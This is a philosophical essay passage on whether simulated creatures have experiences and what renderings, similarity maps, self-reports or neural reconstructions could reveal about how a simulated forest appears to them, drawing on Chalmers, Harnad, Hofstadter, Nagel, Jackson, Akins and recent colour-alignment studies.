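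Chalmers answers in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that organisational invariance holds for mentality in general, so he can agree that simulated ice isn't cold and still hold that a simulated mind is a mind. He distinguished virtual libraries from virtual kittens in a similar way. Harnad (2012) replies in *The causal topography of cognition* that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it.

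Harnad thinks a robot would be a better candidate for a mind if it could do everything a person can do with real objects, though even that would be no guarantee. He adds that simulated surroundings can connect a creature's symbols only to simulated objects, and that this doesn't count. But if a robot in a real forest and a creature in a simulated one run the same program on the same numbers, it seems odd that the source of the numbers should matter. Harnad would probably reject the example because he expects most of what happens in such a robot not to be computation, in which case a simulated creature couldn't be its exact counterpart.

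If Harnad is right, a rendering shows how simulated things look to users. It may also tell us about real things, since engineers can test a rocket design in a simulation before building it. Harnad doesn't apply this reasoning to pictures, but it suggests that the view from the copy's eye could be a good guide to what Nora would see in a real forest of that kind, even though the copy would have no experience.

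### A hurricane in a computer's memory

Hofstadter (1981) takes the opposite side in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue between three students. Chris, a physics student, says that a simulated hurricane obviously isn't a hurricane, because the machine room doesn't flood. Sandy, a philosophy student, replies that Chris is looking from outside the simulation, and that a detailed enough program could include simulated people on the ground who would experience the wind and rain as we do.

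Sandy says that we need "computational glasses" to see the storm from outside. The storm breaks no wires in the computer, but someone who looks at the structures coded in its memory will find broken links and drastically altered values, which Sandy counts as the devastation.

Sandy compares this to amateur radio, where an operator hears only the buzzes of Morse code but readily talks about the person at the other end. Pat, a biology student, replies that a real person is sending the code, which reveals that person as a shadow reveals an object. Pat says there is no storm behind the simulated hurricane, so all we have is a shadow. Sandy eventually admits that it is rather silly to call the simulation a hurricane, but thinks the case is different for thought. Sandy argues that billions of physically different brains all think, so thinking must be an abstract pattern that a computer could also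 have.

The glasses work much like a renderer, which also needs a rule for which stored numbers stand for wind and which for rain. The renderer can reveal a storm that we would never notice in a list of numbers. This is a substantive reply to people who say that the computer contains only electrical charges.

Even if Sandy is right about all of this, the glasses may show us the storm without showing how it feels to anyone in it. Suppose the memory records that 300 drops a minute hit a woman's arm and that the nerves in her skin are 80 per cent active. One renderer draws the drops, another draws her wet sleeve, and a third colours the nerves red. All three decode the memory correctly. None gives the viewer her sensation of rain, and we could make all three pictures without knowing whether she has one.

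The radio has the same limitation. If the operator in Fiji reports that he is standing in the rain, his listener knows roughly how that feels, but only because the listener has the same kind of skin and has been out in the rain. Skill at Morse code would not give him that knowledge. Sandy's claim that the simulated people would experience the rain as we do therefore needs two premises in addition to the glasses, that experience depends on an abstract pattern and that their pattern is the same as ours.

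### Living brains

More recent writers have found further positions between Harnad's and Hofstadter's. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, separates two questions that people often merge: whether the right computation is enough for consciousness, and whether a digital computer can be conscious. Someone who thinks the brain's computation is at least partly analogue might answer yes to the first and no to the second. Someone else might think that computation isn't enough but that a digital computer with suitable hardware could still be conscious. If either is right, whether the creatures in a simulated forest have experiences could depend on the machine running the simulation, even though two machines could produce identical pictures.

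The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block both argued in 2025 that consciousness may depend on the biological processes that keep an organism alive. *Only what is alive can be conscious* describes even a single neuron as a complicated machine that constantly regenerates the material it needs to keep existing, a process called autopoiesis. We can move a program from one computer to another because we can separate what it does from what the computer is made of. According to this argument, that separation is difficult and probably impossible in a brain.

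A programmer could add self-maintenance to a simulation by giving the creature in the forest an energy level that falls every hour and simulated cells that break down unless it eats. But the computer running the simulation gets its power from the mains and doesn't deteriorate when the creature starves. Defenders of the biological view would presumably say that the creature only depicts a living thing. Someone sympathetic to Hofstadter would answer that the cells really do break down, at the level of the simulation. This is the same disagreement as the one about the hurricane, and simulating the cells in more detail won't settle it.

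*Can artificial intelligence be conscious?* argues that it would be odd for consciousness to depend on material rather than function. Octopus brains differ greatly from ours and have no cortex, but most people infer from octopuses' complex, goal-directed behaviour that they are conscious. The example counts strongly against the view that consciousness requires a brain like ours, but not against Seth or Block, because an octopus is alive and has neurons.

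Still, nobody has identified a process in living cells that experience requires, so the biological view is only a hypothesis. If it is right, a simulated creature experiences nothing, so a picture of the creature can't show what it experiences. As on Harnad's view, the picture could at most help us predict what a living animal with similar senses would experience.

### The mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to rule out conscious programs by logic, without waiting for biologists to find the missing process. He works at Google DeepMind, though according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), he states that the paper doesn't reflect his employer's views. His main argument has four steps:

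1. Voltages in a chip vary continuously, though they tend to settle near certain stable values.
2. To treat a range of voltages as the symbol 1 is a further step, which requires a "mapmaker" who already has concepts.
3. Concepts come from experience. Nobody has the concept of red without having experienced red.
4. Computation therefore presupposes a conscious being and can't produce one.

Lerchner illustrates the second step with a device that goes through a fixed sequence of voltages. With one key for interpreting them, the sequence is a melody, and with others it is the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. Nothing about the voltages makes one key more correct than another.

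This is close to the worry about sand, and part of Chalmers's answer applies. The example describes a single run. If we also consider what the device would do with other inputs, many of the keys will stop working, though some may still work. Shagrir argues that one system can implement several automata at once, and that this is a problem for anyone who thinks implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, because the system might then have several different minds.

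Functionalists can also question the second step directly. Lerchner points out that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that the computation ignores. But the next circuit in the chip typically responds to both voltages in the same way, and would do so even if all humans had disappeared. If functionalists need only a pattern of causes, the chip has one whether or not anyone calls a voltage "1". The third step has a similar weakness. Lerchner takes the abstract states of a computation to be concepts in somebody's mind, but for a functionalist they are positions in a causal pattern, which don't have to come from anyone's experience.

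Lerchner's second argument is that when a program represents pain, a circuit switches because the voltage has crossed a threshold, not because anything hurts. That is true, but a neuron likewise fires because charged particles cross its membrane. Hofstadter's character Sandy makes the same point about a cash register. If it can't really add because it only turns gears, then people can't really add either, because they only fire neurons. Lerchner would answer that pain in a brain is a physical process and so can have physical effects, but a functionalist will say the same about pain in a chip.

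Lerchner also compares simulated minds to simulated photosynthesis, which produces no glucose. His logic doesn't settle whether seeing is more like making glucose or like adding. He uses the same distinction against Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. A chip that copies a neuron's electrical signals, he argues, leaves out its metabolism, much as a mechanical heart pumps blood but releases no hormones. But patients with mechanical hearts suffer measurable effects, whereas Chalmers's argument is about a person whose chips change nothing he says or does.

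*Computation enables action*, a reply to Lerchner on LessWrong, praises some of his concepts but calls it absurd to think that machine consciousness is impossible, because biological brains aren't magical. Lerchner can agree that brains aren't magical, since he allows that an artificial system, living or not, could be conscious if it were made in the right way. He denies that its program could make it conscious. Unlike Harnad, he also thinks that a robot's sensors make no difference, since connecting a weather model to a barometer doesn't turn the model into weather.

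If we apply his view to pictures, a renderer is one more key for interpreting stored numbers. It draws certain numbers as a leaf because its programmers intended them to represent one, but another program could play the same numbers as music. The picture would then show how the programmers interpret the numbers, and there would be no inhabitant with a view of its own.

### What the hardware might feel

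If experience depends on what a system is physically made of, a computer might have experience unrelated to its program. *If digital computers are conscious, they are conscious at the hardware level* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer cube_flipper, develops this idea. The author accepts Lerchner's premises about symbols but, as a panpsychist, thinks everything is conscious to some degree. This leaves the question of what a computer's experience is like and whether it resembles what the program describes.

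The author says that any theory of consciousness needs a translation function, a rule that takes physical states and gives the corresponding experiences. The same rule must work for brains, computers and everything else. If experience belongs to programs, the rule has to work out voltages from electromagnetic fields, bits from voltages, and the program's variables from bits, before it can get to an experience. It also has to include conventions that engineers invented, such as the standard format for storing fractions. A rule that goes directly from the shape of the electromagnetic field to an experience would be simpler, and the author thinks we should favour it for that reason. The author offers one such rule as a prototype, without claiming to justify it fully. (The post mentions that Abram Demski, who believes that experience is computational, wrote up the argument from simplicity and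 disagreed with it.)

If the emulation is accurate, Nora's copy looks at the simulated leaf and says that it looks green. But on this view, what the machine experiences, if anything, depends on the fields in its chips, which don't have the shape of the fields in Nora's brain. The experience could be nothing like seeing a leaf. It also couldn't influence what the copy says, because engineers design digital circuits so that small disturbances in the fields don't change any bits.

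In the comments on the post, a reader asks how anyone could know that they weren't in the copy's position. The copy talks about its experiences because of the way its simulated neurons and fields interact, and Nora's real neurons and fields interact in the same way. If the copy's talk has nothing to do with what it feels, hers might not either. The author answers that we know our own experience by having it and can't prove it to ourselves by reasoning about what we say. The author also suggests that fields in a real brain act on its neurons, in which case Nora's experience could help cause her words. This would distinguish her from the copy, but the copy would insist just as firmly that it was seeing green.

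The reader also thinks the complaint about bits proves too much. If we gradually alter a circuit that adds numbers, there is no exact point at which it stops adding, yet some circuits do add, and we can use them to count things. The reader acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. We can say that a circuit adds because it does what we want from addition, but an experience shouldn't depend on what an outsider wants.

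If the hardware view is right, the picture on the monitor reveals almost nothing about experience. Two computers with different chips could run the same simulated forest and produce the same pictures, and even the same conversations among the inhabitants, while having different experiences. A single computer might also have much the same experience whether it was simulating the forest or processing a company's payroll.

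The hardware view also undermines the argument about the screen, although the post doesn't discuss it. Removing a graphics card leaves the simulated brain's states the same but changes the electrical activity in the computer. If experience depends on that activity, removing the card could change the experience or end part of it. Switching the rendering on to find out how the forest appears from inside might then alter what the computer feels without changing anything in the forest.

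## What could show how things appear to an inhabitant

Suppose the hardware view and the other doubts about simulated minds are wrong, and a creature in the forest has experiences. It isn't a copy of anyone, and its eyes have only two receptors, $U$ for ultraviolet and $V$ for everything else. The people running the simulation have more access to it than any biologist has had to an animal. They can read every value in its brain and pause the simulation for as long as they like. They can also save the state, show the creature a leaf, restore the state and show it a flower, so that each is the first thing it sees that morning.

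### A bat, and a scientist in a grey room

In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Many bats find their way in the dark by calling and listening to the echoes, and Nagel assumed that this feels like something to them. He argued that we can't find out what it feels like, because an experience belongs to a particular point of view, while scientists aim for descriptions that don't depend on one. A full account of the bat's ears and brain could give us a schematic idea, perhaps of sensing things ahead in three dimensions, but we still wouldn't know what the sensing is like.

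The state of a simulated brain is a scientific description of this kind. Someone with completely different senses could read the same numbers and apply the same update rule. By Nagel's reasoning, that person could know all the numbers and still not know how the forest appears to the creature.

In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, a scientist called Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white monitor. She learns everything physical there is to know about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red, and he concluded that a complete physical account leaves out some truths about people.

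The people running the simulation resemble Mary, except that they have no way to get the experience they lack. Mary has ordinary eyes, so she can learn what red looks like by leaving her room and seeing a tomato. Human eyes have no counterpart of $U$, so a viewer who sees the flower drawn in violet learns only how violet looks to people.

Most physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, accept that something changes for Mary but deny that her books left out a fact. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow say she gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red. Earl Conee says she becomes acquainted with red, just as someone who knows all about Sydney can become acquainted with it only by going there. Others think she comes to know an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows Bruce Wayne's height and then hears how tall Batman is. On all these views, the creature's experience could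 be nothing more than the state of its brain, yet people could read all of that state and still be unable to imagine the experience.

Daniel Dennett disagrees. If Mary really knew everything physical about colour vision, he says, she would know how red was going to affect her in every respect, and the tomato wouldn't surprise her. The creature's state would then be enough in principle. It would be hard to use, since nobody could hold in mind the numbers for even a simulated fly's brain. (Jackson himself later became a physicalist, and said in 2023 that he no longer accepts his argument.)

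Stimulating a viewer's brain might produce a new colour experience without the missing receptor. V. S. Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard described a colour-blind man with synaesthesia, a condition in which one kind of perception triggers another. When he looked at numbers, he saw colours that he had never seen in the world, which he called "Martian colours". His case suggests that a new colour experience may need only the right brain activity. But the result of stimulation would depend on the viewer's brain, and there is no reason to expect a human brain to be capable of the creature's kind of activity.

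### Building a quality space

Even if we can't imagine the creature's sensations, we might be able to map how they are related. In such a map, called a quality space, the distance between two sensations represents how different they are to the creature. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes the standard procedure for making one. Researchers collect judgements of how similar pairs of stimuli are, then use a program to arrange the stimuli as points whose distances fit those judgements as closely as possible. This second step is called multidimensional scaling.

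The creature may not be able to rate colours from 0 to 7, but it can learn to pick the odd one out of three surfaces for a reward. Once it has learned the task, the experimenters can save its state and restore it after every trial, so it never gets tired or bored.

Suppose these tests show that the creature just notices a difference of 0.1 in either receptor's response, and that its judgements fit a simple formula for the number of noticeable steps between two surfaces:

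$$d = \frac{\sqrt{(U_1 - U_2)^2 + (V_1 - V_2)^2}}{0.1}$$

The leaf, at (0.1, 0.3), is then 8 steps from the flower, at (0.9, 0.3). The berry is at the same point as the leaf. All possible surfaces fit in a flat square.

Human colour space has three dimensions, commonly called hue, saturation and lightness. In three dimensions, four points can all be equally far from each other, like the corners of a triangular pyramid. In two dimensions, as in the creature's colour space, only three can. A person may therefore find four colours all equally different from one another, but no four of the creature's sensations can be related in that way. No one-to-one match between the two spaces can preserve all the similarities, so the creature's colours can't simply be ours.

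The creature's colours could still be some of ours. A flat square might fit inside human colour space as a slice, although human space is probably too uneven for a perfect fit. The creature's colours could be our greys and blues, our browns and yellows, or colours no human has seen. Many slices would fit about equally well, and the creature's judgements give no reason to prefer one.

Another difficulty is that exchanging $U$ and $V$ can swap the positions of objects within the square. If the forest also contains chalk, at (0.3, 0.9), and mud, at (0.3, 0.1), the exchange swaps the flower with the chalk and the leaf with the mud.

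| Pair | Steps apart | The same pair with $U$ and $V$ exchanged | Steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower and leaf | 8.0 | Chalk and mud | 8.0 |
| Flower and mud | 6.3 | Chalk and leaf | 6.3 |
| Flower and chalk | 8.5 | Chalk and flower | 8.5 |
| Leaf and mud | 2.8 | Mud and leaf | 2.8 |

An imagined second creature has the sensation when looking at the flower that the first has when looking at chalk, and so on for every surface. Both creatures notice the same differences and pick the same odd ones out. Their quality spaces are identical, so the experimenters can't tell from the space which creature they are testing. This is the inverted spectrum again, without the asymmetries that would reveal most human inversions. A square also keeps its shape when flipped or turned by 90 degrees, which gives eight arrangements, counting the original. Some of these swap weak responses with strong ones.

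Most creatures would have a less regular space of qualities. If differences in $V$ counted double, chalk and mud would be 16 steps apart while the flower and the leaf stayed at 8, and exchanging the axes would show up in the tests. The flips would show up too if the creature noticed small differences more easily in weak signals than in strong ones. An uneven space therefore rules out exchanging the creature's own qualities among themselves, but another creature could still have entirely different qualities in the same arrangement.

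### Matching colours without their names

How much can researchers learn from similarities alone? Suppose a person rates red and pink 1 apart, pink and green 6 apart, and red and green 7 apart. A second person's ratings arrive without names. Colours $a$ and $b$ are 7 apart, $a$ and $c$ are 1 apart, and $b$ and $c$ are 6 apart. Only one assignment fits, in which $a$ is red, $b$ is green and $c$ is pink. With more colours, a program looks for the assignment $\pi$ that makes the total mismatch as small as possible:

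$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i,j}\left(D_{ij} - D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are the two tables of ratings.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, did this with 93 colours. They used an online service to recruit 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, and checked those reports with an online version of a standard test. There are 4,371 possible pairs of colours, including each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time. They drew two such groups at random, aligned the groups' tables without using the colours' names, then used the names to count the correct matches. Their alignment method, a form of optimal transport, can spread a colour over several possible partners. They repeated this process 20 times for each kind of comparison.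 The table gives the average percentage of colours whose correct partner ranked first, in the top three or in the top five.

| Groups compared | First choice | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51 | 83 | 94 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57 | 87 | 95 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Chance | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

The mixed comparison gave low figures even though the two groups largely agree about which colours are alike. In the example that the researchers show in detail, the groups' ratings have a correlation of 0.66 if one assumes that red goes with red. But reddish and greenish colours lie close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the typical one, and this was probably enough to make the alignment fail.

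Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that two people whose structures don't match must have different colour experiences, but they don't think a match guarantees that the experiences are the same. If they are right, the method is better at showing that an inhabitant's colours differ from a viewer's than at showing that they are the same. The colour-blind groups are the nearest human counterpart to the creature with two receptors.

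The results also concern groups rather than individuals, as Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, pointed out in University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025). Aligning two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each, which is a lot to ask of a human volunteer but not of a simulated inhabitant whose state researchers can restore.

Language models are the clearest reason not to treat a match as sufficient. An earlier study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), had two of OpenAI's models rate the same 93 colours, each given as a code of the kind web designers use. GPT-4's structure matched that of people with typical vision for 91.4 per cent of the colours, and the older GPT-3.5's for 11.8 per cent. Two standard formulas for the distance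 between colours matched only 4.3 and 5.4 per cent, so GPT-4 wasn't just applying one of those. The match between GPT-4 and the colour-blind participants was at chance, one colour in 93.

GPT-4's score is higher than the 51 per cent for two groups of people, but the comparison with GPT-4 pooled the ratings of all participants with typical vision, which presumably reduced the noise. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble each other. In the main test, GPT-4 received no images of the colours, and a version that received coloured patches did slightly worse. The researchers say they don't consider such models conscious. An inhabitant could likewise have a human colour space because its makers trained it on what people write about colours.

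Some sets of distances don't determine which item is which, however many ratings one collects. If pink and green were 7 apart in the small example, like red and green, red and pink would be interchangeable. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, prove more generally that any relabelling that leaves all the distances the same also leaves the total mismatch $L$ the same. They tried nine hues at equal intervals around an idealised colour wheel, which one can rotate by any number of places without changing any distance. Searching 64 times as much reduced the average misplacement only from 0.638 to 0.623. Alignment never failed badly for an irregular set of nine points. People's ratings of nine evenly spaced hues also aligned correctly after enough searching, because people don't perceive those hues as evenly spaced.

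Xu and Kanan recommend choosing the stimuli with this in mind. They aligned 93 sets of internal responses from image-processing networks, each split into two halves that ought to match. When they replaced the evenly spaced hues with nine chosen by their method, the share of alignments that went badly wrong fell from 75 to 2 per cent. They also list a five-by-five grid as a symmetrical design, and someone testing the creature might well use one, with five levels of $U$ and five of $V$.

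Irregular stimuli wouldn't reveal the difference between the two creatures whose qualities are exchanged, though Xu and Kanan don't discuss such a case. The creatures give the same ratings for every pair, so a program with well-chosen surfaces would correctly match flower with flower and chalk with chalk. Flowers would still look different to the two creatures.

Some researchers would deny that. Structuralists start from the relations between experiences. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026) quotes the philosopher Holger Lyre as saying that each experience depends on all the others. If an experience is green only because of its place among all the other colours, a creature with a flat colour space has no green, since it lacks most of those other colours. But the symmetrical creature is a problem for a strict version of this view.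 The flower and the chalk have exactly corresponding places in its colour space, so they should look the same to it if place alone determined how they look, but they are 8.5 steps apart. A structuralist could reply that being different from each other is also a relation. On this view, the creature has two distinct sensations, and there is nothing further to know about which is which.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen argues that even two people whose colour experiences have the same structure may not see the same colours. If they saw red differently, he says, they could also see every other colour differently, and the structures would still match.

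Bosten and Franklin raise a more practical objection in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (2025), a response to a study of children's colour judgements by Moriguchi and others. They argue that models of early visual signals already account well for similarity ratings, so the ratings can't isolate whatever is specific to experience. They also show that the apparent differences between children and adults could come from noisier answers by the younger children. The objection about early signals applies to simulated inhabitants too. With access to the simulation's whole state, one could build a separate quality space for a creature's receptors and for each later stage of its brain. These spaces might well differ, and one would need a theory of consciousness to decide which of them reflects the creature's experience.

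### Dials in the bat's brain

All these maps leave out how the sensations feel. In two 1993 papers, *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* and *A Bat Without Qualities*, the philosopher Kathleen Akins questioned Nagel's conclusion that science can never supply this. She suggested that scientists might find out more about an alien point of view than Nagel allowed, including whether there is one.

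Learning what an animal can't detect rules out some ways things could appear to it. Monkeys don't detect infrared light, so they don't see it. In the same way, the leaf and the berry can't differ in colour for the creature with two receptors. Learning what an animal can distinguish is also informative. If it can tell red from green, its experiences of them probably differ.

Akins used neuroscience to question the common view that sonar gives bats a model of the space around them, much as vision does for us. In the part of a bat's brain that processes echoes, particular regions deal with the target's distance, its direction or the bat's own speed. Akins compared these regions to dials in front of a tiny pilot, the "wingflapper", but argued that the bat needs no pilot because a few simple rules could connect the dials to the wings. If that's right, the bat's sonar probably doesn't represent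 moths or trees as objects, and it may make little sense to say the bat has a point of view.

Akins's account affects which pictures could be right, though she didn't write about renderings. An artist who wants to show the forest as a bat hears it will probably draw trees and moths in unusual colours. If sonar doesn't represent objects, such a drawing is wrong whatever the colours. The simulated fly that steers by a single number for an odour would raise a similar problem, if it had experiences.

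In *A Bat Without Qualities*, Akins goes further, arguing that Nagel assumes we can separate what an experience represents from how it feels, so that scientists might explain the first and miss the second. She asks us to picture a messy office and then take away everything the picture represents, including the colours and shapes of the papers on the desk. We have no idea how to do this and keep the look of the office. So our intuitions don't clearly separate what an experience represents from how it feels, and we shouldn't assume in advance that a science of what bats represent will leave out what it is like to be one.

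Akins might therefore ask what the two creatures with exchanged qualities have exchanged. Both represent the flower as high in ultraviolet and the chalk as low, and perhaps no quality remains to exchange once we set that aside. The defender of exchanged qualities can't describe a further quality, but that doesn't prove there is none.

In *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, Allen-Hermanson criticises both papers. He thinks the evidence that bats follow simple rules is weak. Many neurons in human hearing also respond only to a simple feature such as frequency, yet we still hear complex things. If a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues as if it remembered what it was chasing, whereas some snakes would start the hunt again from the beginning. Some bats choose prey by how fast the insect beats its wings, and they get better at this with training.

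Bats also use their eyes. The little brown bat, the species Akins concentrated on, can see moving stripes about 4 millimetres wide. When partly deafened, it can avoid strings 2 millimetres thick by sight in dim light. Early experiments may have missed this because ordinary laboratory lighting dazzled the animals. So the bat may see objects even if its sonar doesn't represent them. Allen-Hermanson concludes that bats are almost certainly conscious, though this also depends on a theory that links consciousness to representing the world. He notes that Akins's standard for having a point of view, which includes recognising an object as one encountered before, comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson and not from neuroscience.

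He agrees, in discussing the messy office, that we can't imagine how an experience feels without imagining what it represents, but it doesn't follow that we could work out the feeling from the representation. This seems right, and it limits what Akins's thought experiment can establish. However, Nagel's defenders haven't shown that the feeling can be separated from the representation.

Akins was more cautious than some of her admirers. After surveying the bat's brain, she admitted that she had gained disappointingly little insight into the bat's subjective state, and she took no stand on whether there is anything it is like to be a bat. Allen-Hermanson is slightly more hopeful. Some people who have learned to find their way by echoes report odd experiences of hearing, so perhaps a bat's sonar is a form of hearing too. He adds that this approach is useless for animals whose senses we don't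 share, so it wouldn't help with the creature's perception of ultraviolet.

### Asking the creature

If the creature can talk, people outside the simulation can ask it how the leaf looks, but it might give the same answer whether or not it experienced anything.

For example, according to *the state of ai consciousness research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that language models strongly endorse the statement "I am phenomenally conscious", and that models trained further on people's ratings of their answers endorse it more strongly. That training may conceivably have changed what the models experience, if they experience anything, but it could just as easily have changed only their answers.

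Since the creature is part of the simulation, its makers can trace every word of its answers back to the stored values and the update rule that produced it. A functionalist might say that this trace includes the creature's experience. Harnad or Lerchner would say that it includes only symbols or voltages and that the creature feels nothing. Both sides predict the same answers, so the answers don't help decide between them.

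The evidence would be stronger if inhabitants who had never encountered human ideas began to wonder whether leaves look the same to all of them, because we couldn't explain that as imitation. But their makers could still trace the question back through the simulation's earlier states, and the two sides could still disagree about what it shows.

If we assume that the creature has experiences, its reports become more useful, because we can check whether they depend on what happens inside it. The same post describes a test by Jack Lindsey at the AI company Anthropic. He inserted a concept into a model's internal activity, and the model reported an "injected thought" before it had written anything about the concept. Similarly, someone could secretly raise the creature's $U$ signal while it looks at a leaf and see whether it says that the leaf has changed. If it does, its reports depend partly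 on its senses, as well as on its habits of speech.

But even honest, well-informed reports have the same limit as the quality space. The two creatures with exchanged qualities would learn their colour words from the same flowers and chalk, so both would honestly describe those things in the same way.

### Pictures made from brain activity

Another way to use the creature's state is to turn its brain activity back into an image, as neuroscientists already do with animals. In *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* (2025), Joel Bauer, Troy Margrie and Claudia Clopath reconstructed 10-second films that mice had watched, using recordings from the mice's visual cortex. They used a computer model that predicts how the neurons will respond to a given film, and adjusted the pixels of an artificial film until the predicted responses fitted the recorded ones.

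Researchers judge a film reconstructed from a mouse's neural activity by comparing it with the film on the mouse's screen. A good reconstruction shows that the neurons carried information about that film. It doesn't show how the film appeared to the mouse, because nobody can compare the reconstruction with the mouse's experience. Like a rendered view of a simulated world, the reconstruction is made of pixels for people to watch.

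For a simulated creature, the model of the neurons could be perfect, because its makers have the actual program. The method would still fail to show how things appear to the creature. The agent described earlier receives frames with red and green exchanged and has first-layer weights to match, so its activity after the first layer is the same as the original agent's. If only one pixel value could cause each agent's activity when it looks at the leaf, searching for that value would give green for the original agent and red for the altered one. Yet if experience depends on what happens after the first layer, the leaf looks the same to both agents. The reconstructions differ because they recover each agent's input, which we already had.

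A program would also have to guess whether to draw a leaf or a berry for the creature in the forest, because the two are metamers for the creature and nothing in its brain distinguishes them. If the forest has more leaves than berries, a program that favours common objects will draw a leaf. Many programs that reconstruct images from human brain scans include an image generator trained on photographs, which adds plausible detail where the scan has none. Such a program might give the leaf crisp veins that the creature's eyes are too coarse to detect.

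Reconstruction is more useful for finding where information is lost. The creature's makers could reconstruct the flower and the leaf from the creature's receptors, then from each later stage of its brain. If the two came out different at the first two stages and alike at the third, the difference in ultraviolet would have been lost between the second and third. To see this on a monitor, though, the makers would first have to pick a visible colour to represent ultraviolet.
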